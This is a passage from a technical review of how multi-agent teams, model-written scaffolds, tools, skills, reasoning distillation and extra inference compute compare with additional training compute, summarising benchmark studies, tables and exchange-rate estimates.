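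Chance errors push in the same direction. If a single agent is lucky, its score rises and the team's apparent gain falls by the same amount. With 20 tasks and a true success rate of 45%, the typical error in the single agent's score is 11 points. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove that chance errors alone produce a negative slope when researchers plot the gain against the single agent's score. These errors probably affect Kim and colleagues' regression too, because the single-agent runs in their data serve as their own baselines.

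Unequal compute may be another cause, since extra attempts add fewer points when a model already solves most of the tasks. Kim and colleagues report that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as teams with a coordinator, although the average success rates were almost the same. The teams therefore seem to have used more tokens in total, even if their reasoning tokens were matched.

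### Teams compared at equal compute

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared teams with baselines that used comparable compute. Across eight published studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points below baselines that either combined several samples or had a matched limit on some resource. The deficit was 1.2 points against only the baselines with a matched limit. Most of the studies were by researchers already sceptical of teams, so these averages may not represent the wider literature.

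Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also had five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model debate 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, over three rounds. The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 independent samples scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The difference is within the noise, but the data rule out an advantage for debate of more than about 3.5 points. A different design, in which a model combines the agents' answers, scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens.

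Debate can spread mistakes as well as correct them. All five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. *PACE* describes this with a formula much like the one for self-correction. If an agent is right with probability p, a round of discussion corrects a share c of wrong agents, and it misleads a share m of right ones, accuracy changes by

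(1 − p) × c − p × m

Discussion helps only while p, the share of answers that are correct beforehand, is below c/(c + m), where c is the share of wrong answers that discussion corrects and m is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. If c is 30% and m is 20%, the limit is 60%. A stronger model might correct more errors and be harder to mislead. If c is 40% and m is 5%, the limit rises to 89%. So there can be a real threshold, but it should vary with the model and the task.

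Communication can help more when each agent holds different information. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents had to choose among four candidates. Each saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six that favoured the right one. The agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time after debating and 1.0% of the time when they voted without talking, using about as many tokens. But random guessing would score 25%, and one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% using about a thirtieth of the tokens.

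All the agents passed on all their private criteria in only 6% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model did no better in a smaller test, scoring 0% when the evidence was split between agents and 100% when one agent had all of it. Splitting information that fits in one agent's context can therefore make an easy problem almost impossible, and letting the agents communicate did not solve this for either of these two models.

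### Agents that serve users

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on tau2-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. Their team of agents had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed records, and a policy adviser. The same model played all three roles. The team could use up to four times as many output tokens as a fairly long single-agent run.

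Thirteen pairings of a model and a type of business passed the basic technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and about equally well in the other. Across the 12 pairings in the main analysis, the team averaged 28 points lower. Only two pairings had a single-agent score clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, and a third was close to the threshold. The table shows these three, with results for one agent that followed the team's planning and review steps alone.

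| Model and business | Single agent | Team | Team without a token limit | One agent with the team's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, telecoms | 32.7% | 19.3% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecoms | 34.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 44.0% | 45.3% |

Without the token limit, the Gemini team caught up with the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. Across the 13 pairings, runs that hit the limit accounted for 74% of the average loss. In the worst case, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 91.3% to 10.7% on telecoms.

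The checking also did little good. The teams made 43 wrong changes to records, compared with 55 for single agents, a difference that could be due to chance. But the teams failed to make a necessary change more than twice as often as single agents did.

However, this team was badly coordinated. The coordinator could not see the descriptions of the tools it told the other agent to use, and only 25% of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written, far below the 90% minimum Yang and Shi had set in advance. A fix raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main experiment with it. A better-coordinated team might have lost less, or even gained. When a different model played the customer, the GPT-5-nano team beat the single agent by 10 points on the airline tasks, the only clear gain in the study.

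Yang and Shi also measured each model's capability by its scores on the other two types of business, which avoids the problem of chance errors in the baseline. The team's gain fell by about 4 points for every 10-point rise in capability, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15 to a rise of 7. Under the main simulator, the single agent did at least as well as the team at every capability level, but it is unclear from the data whether its advantage grows with capability.

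### Where a team can replace a stronger model

The best evidence that a team can make up for a weak model comes from tasks like financial analysis, where agents can gather information separately and a coordinator can combine short summaries. But the token budget for those tasks was small. Yang and Shi's single agents, by comparison, used an average of about 3,500 to 60,000 output tokens per conversation, depending on the model and the business. A single agent allowed to use that many tokens on the financial tasks might have done much of the same work as the team.

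There is less evidence that weaker models gain more from such teams than stronger ones do. Kim and colleagues' regression had two terms that could have linked a model's general capability to the effects of coordination, and neither differed clearly from zero. In a separate test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer when its agents debated, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Yang and Shi cite three studies in which the benefit of teams shrank as models improved, and one in which small models below a certain capability failed to collaborate. If both patterns hold, teams help models of intermediate capability most, as fuller scaffolds did on software repair.

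Stronger models do not always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on a task where helping others carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Some capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and small incentives for sharing improved their results. Models that lacked the skill to coordinate did about twice as well with an explicit protocol. Some of the apparent effect of model strength may therefore depend on instructions and incentives, which a team's designers can change.

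In programming, whether a team helps seems to depend on how easily the work can be divided. All four of Kim and colleagues' team designs did slightly worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is usually to fix one bug. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. But Hu and colleagues' task-specific subagents raised the scores of two strong models on ProgramBench. Teams can therefore help strong models as well as weak ones when a long task has parts that an agent can finish and test separately.

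## Help that weak models get from strong ones

All the agents in a team have to run during the task, but a strong model can also help a weak one beforehand by writing software, instructions or training data that the weak model later uses on its own. The weak model's results then depend partly on the compute used to train the strong one.

### Scaffolds written by stronger models

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had eight models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. They tested the scaffolds on four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Each model received 195 sample questions with answers and tried out drafts on GPT-5.4-mini. Each finished scaffold then ran on 3,900 questions.

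GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% across the four benchmarks with a plain prompt and 91% with the best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote. The stronger GPT-5.4 scored 62% with a plain prompt, but Qian and colleagues did not give it a scaffold, so the results do not show which model would gain more. The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's average score with scaffolds from different sources.

| Who wrote the scaffold | Score |
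|---|---|
| Nobody (plain prompt) | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| Human researchers | 93.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini gained 19 points from its own scaffolds and 39 from GPT-5.5's, so about half of the gain was possible without a stronger model. The human-designed scaffold, which two of the same researchers had earlier helped develop, beat all the automatically designed ones.

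Every scaffold forced answers into the right format, and nearly all sorted the questions by benchmark and handled each kind differently. Most told the model to reason in steps, and most had a separate method for questions that asked for the least likely option. About half included a program that could answer some questions without calling the model, and only three used a vote. Scaffolds that handled "least likely" questions separately scored 9 points higher on average than those that did not, while scaffolds that asked for reasoning in steps differed from the rest by less than 1 point. These differences do not prove what caused the gains, because better builders may have chosen different techniques.

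### How much of the score is the small model's

In BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change. The text often states this outright, so a program can find the statement and apply a rule. GPT-5.5's scaffolds averaged 100% on BigToM. In the runs that recorded how each answer was produced, code alone answered an average of 94% of the questions in BigToM and between 36% and 51% of those in the other three benchmarks.

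In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions. In a run with a scaffold built by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered nearly all of them and scored 88%. A far weaker model in the same scaffold would have scored the same, because the scaffold hardly used the model. Qian and colleagues do not consider this cheating, since the builder had to discover rules that also worked on questions it had not seen. That is a fair way to judge the builder, but we learn little from it about what GPT-5.4-mini can do.

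GPT-5.5's scaffolds raised the average on the three benchmarks other than BigToM from 48% to 83%, so BigToM does not account for most of the improvement. Scores also rose substantially on MuMA-ToM, which asks about people's goals and beliefs in longer interactions, even though code answered the fewest questions there. Some of the gain therefore came from helping the model to answer.

Code that answers questions without the model is almost bound to help weak models more. If it answers a share s of the questions with accuracy q, and the model alone would have answered those questions with accuracy a, the gain is

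s × (q − a)

If code answers 80% of the questions and 90% of those answers are right, a model that starts at 50% gains 32 points and one that starts at 75% gains 12. The code's accuracy does not depend on the model, so a model with a higher starting score gains less.

Qian and colleagues' second experiment fits this explanation. Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored higher without a scaffold.

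| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% → 89% | 49% → 92% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 57% → 73% | 82% → 77% |
| MMToM-QA (goals inferred from actions) | 41% → 70% | 75% → 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% → 71% | 98% → 96% |

The weaker model gained more than twice as many points on average, and its gains were also larger in log-odds and in the share of errors removed. The two models gained about the same on BigToM, where they started level. The scaffolds tended to turn right answers into wrong ones where Gemini was already strong. These scaffolds therefore substituted for capability, though the comparison covers only two models, from different companies.

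### Tools and written instructions

Tools leave more work to the model, which has to decide when to use them. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on copies of real websites. The agents could click and type, or call tools that combine several browser actions into one, such as running a search. The study varied both the model that wrote the tools and the model that used them. These are the success rates on a discussion site with just over 100 tasks.

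| Who wrote the tools | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 17.5% | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.2% | 33.3% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 | 29.8% | 43.0% | 48.2% |

GPT-5-nano, the weakest model, gained from every set of tools, and most from the set GPT-5 wrote. GPT-5-mini gained only from GPT-5's tools. GPT-5 lost about 8 to 10 points with tools written by the other models, and solved about one more task with its own. A second framework on a different site gave similar results for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, but there GPT-5-mini gained from all three sets. Lou and colleagues conclude that model-written tools help consistently only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that wrote them.

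Good tools can still help a strong model. On the main benchmark, a large set of human-written tools that connect directly to the websites added 12 points to GPT-5-nano's score, 20 to GPT-5-mini's and 13 to GPT-5's. GPT-5 probably gained little from the model-written tools because they were no better than its own browsing.

A strong model can also help through written instructions. When Lou and colleagues turned GPT-4o's tools into plain descriptions of the steps, GPT-5 did better with the descriptions than with the tools or no help, while GPT-5-nano did better with the tools. A tool carries out the steps for the model, but a model given a description has to understand the steps and adapt them to the page.

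In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models "skills" that already helped a strong model. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads when a task calls for it. In six of eight set-ups, the weak model did worse with the skill than without it. The strong model often inspected a file or checked its output even when the skill did not mention it, while the weak model skipped those steps.

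The researchers then used strong models to compare the two models' work, find the missing steps and add them to the skill. The table shows success rates on 200 spreadsheet tasks.

| Model | No skill | Original skill | Skill rewritten for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (4 billion parameters) | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |

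The rewritten skills also helped the strong model, GPT-5.4, which scored 59.0% with no skill and 67.5% with the original. It scored 76.5% with the version for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the version for GPT-5.4-mini. Compared with no skill, the first version added 33 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 17.5 for GPT-5.4, while the second added 3.5 for GPT-5.4-mini and 22 for GPT-5.4. Whether a skill is a substitute or a complement can therefore depend on which weak model is compared, even when the tasks and the strong model stay the same.

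Other studies of skills are just as mixed. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) gave six models a library of skills written with GPT-4o, and small open models improved the most. With the library, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 98.5% on ALFWorld, a simulated household, slightly above GPT-4o's 96.3%. In *SkillOpt* (2026), skills developed on GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on spreadsheet tasks by 9.4 points, but raised the weaker GPT-5.4-nano's by only 3.0. On a set of mathematics problems, however, the weaker model gained slightly more.

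Models can also benefit from skills developed by themselves or by weaker models. In *SkillOpt*, models that developed their own skills obtained 56% to 74% of the gain they got from skills developed by a stronger model. In *WikiSkill* (2026), mathematics skills developed with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 33.0% to 67.5%. Much of a skill's value evidently comes from trying tasks and recording what worked, which a weak model can do too.

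### Training on a stronger model's reasoning

In reasoning distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes out solutions to many problems. Researchers usually discard the solutions with wrong answers, then fine-tune a smaller model (the student) on the rest. Unlike a scaffold, a tool or a skill, distillation changes the student's weights.

According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned its Qwen students on about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1, without using reinforcement learning on the students. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter student would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is about one five-thousandth of the compute that Scher and colleagues estimate for R1, not counting the student's own pre-training.

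*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The student did better on every benchmark than a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives the two models' average scores as 71.6 and 58.5. But when Mistral made a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 60.7 and 58.9, so the advantage of distillation varies widely.

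Small students seem to need far more examples than large ones. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's students with Qwen2.5 models trained on s1K, a small set of carefully chosen long solutions. The table shows their accuracy on MATH.

| Student's parameters | Trained on s1K | DeepSeek's students |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.6% | 81.8% |
| 7 billion | 74.0% | 88.2% |
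| 14 billion | 79.4% | 90.4% |
| 32 billion | 87.0% | 91.4% |

The larger dataset's advantage fell from 39 points to 4 when the students were larger. On the harder GPQA questions, the two 32-billion-parameter students scored about the same, while the two 1.5-billion-parameter students scored 18% and 40%. A large model may already have most of the necessary skills and need only a few examples of how to use them at length. But the two groups of students started from different checkpoints and were trained differently, which could explain part of the difference.

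*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students often learned less from long solutions, or from a very large teacher, than from shorter solutions or a smaller teacher. The problem was worse for students without post-training, and usually for those with little specialised training in mathematics. DeepSeek's smallest student still did well after training on long solutions. The amount of data may explain this, since *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that training on a small number of long solutions makes small students much worse.

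*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the 2025 experiments on students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and also reported each student's score before distillation. Distillation had lowered the score in most cases, so the original comparison between teachers had largely measured which teacher lowered it less.

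It had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's advantages. Kajitsuka and colleagues ran new tests on 15 reasoning tasks where the students were far behind the teachers, and let each teacher supply every solution it got right. Distillation now usually helped. When the teachers differed in size, it helped consistently on 11 tasks, and on eight of those there were signs that the smallest students learned better from the smaller teacher. When the teachers differed in the length of their solutions, a similar pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions. Most of these results come from single training runs and small test sets.

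The newest results by student size suggest that very small students often cannot finish a solution, while larger ones have less left to learn. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gave students the beginning of a correct solution and measured how often they completed it. Students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters finished 71%, 85% and 92% of the solutions. On a harder subset, success rose from 48% for the smallest student to 85% for the largest. The gain from distillation shrank at 4 billion parameters because that student could already complete most of the solutions. Distillation may therefore be another case where the gain peaks at an intermediate size.

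A student's own training compute can greatly understate the compute behind its abilities. Epoch AI counts three contributions: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the student's training data. Policies usually count only the first, which matters if a cap on training compute applies to each model separately.

### How much compute reasoning training takes

The first reasoning models gained a great deal from a small addition to their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, probably its base model. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%, though o1 also reasoned for longer. Reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples, took about 20% as much compute as pre-training. Its score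 on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71%.

Such large returns depend on a capable model to start from. They also encouraged developers to do much more reasoning training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 10% of pre-training compute would nearly match pre-training within five months. Growth must then slow, because reasoning training cannot keep growing faster than a developer's total supply of compute.

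xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, according to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He adds that the model's performance does not seem to have improved much as a result. The first stages of reasoning training may thus have been unusually productive.

Some developers use a smaller share. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives a full account of one set of models, in which reinforcement learning took about 17% of the total, excluding some of the data generation. That figure is based on hours of chip time, and chips do fewer operations per hour when a model is generating text, so the share of FLOP was probably lower. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total compute for models with 50 million parameters to 28%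 for those with 680 million. This increase matches the industry trend, but these models are far too small to predict the best share for a leading model.

### Turning long inference into better training data

In the examples so far, the teacher was stronger than the student because it had more training. Ord describes a loop in which a model becomes its own teacher by using more inference compute. The developer lets the model reason at length or search for good answers, then trains a new model of the same size to produce equally good answers quickly. The developer then repeats the process with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

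How far the loop can go depends on whether long inference is a complement to capability or a substitute for it. Suppose that long inference initially raises a model's log-odds of success by g, that the next model keeps a share k of this gain, and that the gain from long inference changes by a factor of r each round. If r is below 1, the total improvement approaches

k × g / (1 − r)

With g = 1, k = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the limit is 2.5, which would take a model from 20% to 75%. If long inference helps stronger models at least as much as weaker ones, r is 1 or more and the formula sets no limit, though other obstacles might.

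The best evidence that the loop can work comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started as a network with no training in Go. A search program used the network to examine thousands of possible continuations before each move, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. Ord calculates that DeepMind repeated this cycle about 1,160 times over 40 days. Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional player; the best human players are in the low 3,000s. With search, its rating was 5,185. Search still added more than 2,000 points, so training had not absorbed all of its benefit, but the system's progress had levelled off.

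Evidence from language models supports parts of the loop. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved by learning from its own attempts, and DeepSeek selected good outputs from a partly trained model as training data for R1. Ord also cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. But R1 still reasons at length to reach its high scores. Ord's loop would require the quick answers to improve too, so that each new round of long inference started from a higher level. In October 2025, he wrote that no laboratory was yet known to have used the loop successfully for language models.

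Ord writes that the loop could fail if progress levels off quickly, each round needs a larger model, or the rounds take too long. The training data also have to be better than what the model would write without the extra inference. The rules of Go determine who won, and a program can test code or check a formal proof. An essay has no such test, so a model would have to judge it, and the judge's mistakes would enter the next round's training data. Choosing answers by vote would also pass on the most common mistakes of the model that wrote them. He thinks the loop might therefore work in some domains, such as mathematics and programming, but not in others.

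## The exchange rate between enhancement and training compute

Gains from enhancements are measured in different units, such as points on a mathematics test or finished programming tasks. Davidson and colleagues converted them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses each gain as a multiple of training compute.

### Estimates from published results

Davidson and colleagues searched existing papers, without running experiments of their own, for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, preferably with both models from the same family. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement.

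Wei and colleagues tested chain of thought on PaLM models of different sizes. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% on GSM8K with chain of thought, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% without it. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so the larger model took 540/62, or about 9, times as much training compute. Chain of thought was therefore worth at least a ninefold increase in training compute on this benchmark.

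Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. The table shows five of the enhancements.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on several tests | 10 times |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times |
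| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM8K | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | No change |

The verifier and Toolformer also needed fine-tuning, which took about 0.1% of the original training compute or less.

These figures are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the largest ratio they found on each test, so model sizes at which an enhancement failed had no effect on the estimate. For example, the smallest PaLM model did worse with chain of thought, but the figure for GSM8K is still 9. Google also trained the largest PaLM model on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the Chinchilla rule's 20, and a large model trained on more tokens would have been harder to beat.

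A large factor can also mean that extra training compute does little for the score. Minerva is a version of PaLM with further training on scientific text. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to PaLM's scores and estimated that Minerva's further training combined with voting was worth 6 times the training compute on GSM8K and 1.2 million times on MATH. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

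The benefit of many agent scaffolds can't be meaningfully expressed as a factor of training compute, because a model without the scaffold cannot browse the web or run code at all. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two scaffolds instead. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports on models trained to match scaffolded ones without using the scaffold. Models of the same size fell short, but larger ones could narrow or close the gap. The paper also argues, from an unproven assumption in complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search can solve a class of problems that models limited to short chains of thought cannot solve in general. If so, a model without the scaffold would have to keep growing as the problems got larger, and no single factor could describe the scaffold's benefit.

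### Whether the factor grows with model size

Few enhancements have estimates for more than one model size. Davidson and colleagues give two for a method that retrieves text similar to what the model is predicting. On one dataset, the method improved a model with 172 million parameters as much as 8 times the training compute would have, and a model with 425 million parameters as much as 17 times would have. Both figures are lower bounds that depend on which larger models the original researchers happened to test, so they do not show whether the gain grows with model size.

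Wei and colleagues' scores allow a rough check for chain of thought. Across the three PaLM models, the log-odds of a correct direct answer on GSM8K are almost exactly linear in the logarithm of model size. Extending that line shows how large a model would have to be to match each chain-of-thought score with direct answers.

| PaLM parameters | Score with chain of thought | Size needed without it | Compute-equivalent gain |
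|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.1% | 4.5 billion | 0.6 |
| 62 billion | 29.9% | 3.8 trillion | 60 |
| 540 billion | 56.9% | 100 trillion | 190 |

The factor rises with size, but the last two values come from extending the line far beyond any model Google trained, so they indicate only the direction of the trend.

The factor also depends on the direction of the conversion. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could equally measure how much training compute an enhancement saves at a fixed score. By interpolation, a PaLM model with about 34 billion parameters and chain of thought would match the largest model's score when answering directly. This would reduce training compute by a factor of 16, well below the factor of 60 in the table. The two definitions agree only if the factor is the same at every scale.

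On other tests, chain of thought was worth much less. Davidson and colleagues also estimated the factor from experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023) on a model with 52 billion parameters. It was between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, and the benefit was not noticeably larger at 175 billion parameters. The estimation method failed on an eighth test, of algebra, because the larger model's direct answers were worse than the smaller one's.

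Bellam's experiment with code-search tools allows a similar conversion, because the Qwen3 models' training compute is proportional to their size. This table shows how large a model with text search alone would have to be to match each model with all the tools, again by interpolating in log-odds.

| Qwen3 parameters | Score with all tools | Size needed with text search alone | Compute-equivalent gain |
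|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 7.2% | 1.5 billion | 2.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.6% | 8.4 billion | 5 |
| 4 billion | 21.4% | 10.6 billion | 2.7 |
| 8 billion | 22.5% | 11.2 billion | 1.4 |
| 14 billion | 35.4% | Over 32 billion | Over 2.3 |

The factor has no steady trend. It falls after 1.7 billion parameters but rises at 14 billion, because the 32-billion-parameter model was hardly better than the 14-billion-parameter one at text search. The conversion is therefore sensitive to irregularities in the scores without the enhancement, as well as to the gain.

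### Reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies the same idea to OpenAI's o1. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of their pre-training compute, then divides the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

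The central estimate for Anthropic's models is similar, but the range is 1 to 100. The estimate also depends on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added.

Only part of this factor comes from an enhancement in the narrow sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally, so a total factor of 10 would split into about 3 from each. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so by this rough estimate, increasing inference compute by a little over one order of magnitude had the same effect as increasing training compute by half an order of magnitude.

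The factor varied between tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI warns that it ignored other algorithmic progress, which may have made its estimates too low.

The pairs do not cover a range of base-model sizes, so they cannot show whether the factor changes with scale. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models provide a cleaner comparison, though both had reasoning training. The smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort on AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. By Davidson and colleagues' method, longer reasoning on these benchmarks was equivalent to more than a ninefold increase in training compute, the difference between the two models. On HealthBench Hard, the smaller model at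 high effort scored below the larger one at low effort, so longer reasoning was equivalent to less than a ninefold increase.

### Curves of equal capability

A compute-equivalent gain describes one enhancement at one setting. The full tradeoff can be shown on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per answer on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A curve of equal capability joins the combinations that reach the same score, such as 70%. Moving left along the curve means training less and using more inference, and the slope of the curve is the exchange rate between the two.

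These curves are roughly L-shaped, and the useful trade between training and inference is around the bend. On the left, the curve becomes almost vertical because a model with too little training levels off below 70% however much inference it uses. At the bottom, it becomes almost horizontal because a model has to run at least once to answer, so beyond some point more training cannot reduce the inference needed.

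In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) expect that for most language tasks that don't require specific facts, a developer can save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute per answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the same rate in reverse, equating ten times as much inference compute with 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pre-training compute. It cites Villalobos and Atkinson, so it is not independent confirmation.

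Part of the evidence came from experiments with the board game Hex that varied both the agents' training and the number of moves they searched. For weak agents, 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. The rate was much better for strong agents, where 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced 1.6 of training compute. The tradeoff disappeared as play approached perfection, which required both a well-trained agent and a large search.

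For programming, Villalobos and Atkinson used data from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system, which writes many candidate programs and submits up to ten. Saving one order of magnitude of training compute took about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute, and this rate did not seem to change with scale. If the system could instead test every candidate, six orders of magnitude more inference compute might replace three or more orders of magnitude of training compute, and the possible saving would grow with scale. But Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in this result, because it extends their curve over twice the range of the data. They give no rate for chain of thought, since in 2023 users could mostly only turn it on or off.

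Combining methods can save more training compute. In Hex, the saving from combining two methods, measured in orders of magnitude, was close to the sum of their separate savings. Villalobos and Atkinson think this was a special case, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They put the usual limit on combined savings at two to three orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues also expect diminishing returns. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found them among training algorithms, where several improvements together gave a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplying their separate factors.

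The rate also depends on whether extra inference is counted in samples or in compute. Davidson and colleagues report that a 300-million-parameter AlphaCode model with a million samples beat a 9-billion-parameter one with a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. The smaller model used 1,000 times as many samples, but each took about a thirtieth of the compute, so its total inference compute was about 33 times as high.

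### A check with newer models

Ruiloba Portilla tested the rate on recent models, including reasoning models. He sorted published results on GPQA Diamond into bands by training compute and by the number of tokens the model wrote, and averaged the ten best scores in each combination. He then found how many tokens each compute band needed to reach a score of 70%. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

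He states that using one order of magnitude less training compute therefore requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. But 1.6 million is 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. Both values lie within Villalobos and Atkinson's range. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models from the lower of two neighbouring compute bands needed about ten times as many tokens as models from the higher band.

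The agreement is weaker than it looks. Each compute band on the GPQA chart covers half an order of magnitude, so models from bands ten times apart can differ in training compute by a factor of 3 to 30. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute. If both groups followed the Chinchilla rule, the models with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters, so generating 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many operations, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more.

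Averaging the best models in each band also confounds scale with release date. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* shows that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones trained with the same compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixtyfold a year. At that rate, being released seven months later would give a model the same advantage as ten times the training compute. At the slower rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same advantage would take about two years.

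If the best models in the lower band are newer than those in the upper band, extra inference appears to replace more training compute than it does, and if they are older, it appears to replace less. The models also differ along each curve. The ones that generate few tokens are likely to be older models without reasoning training, so the curve does not show what happens when one model reasons for longer.

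### What the rates leave out

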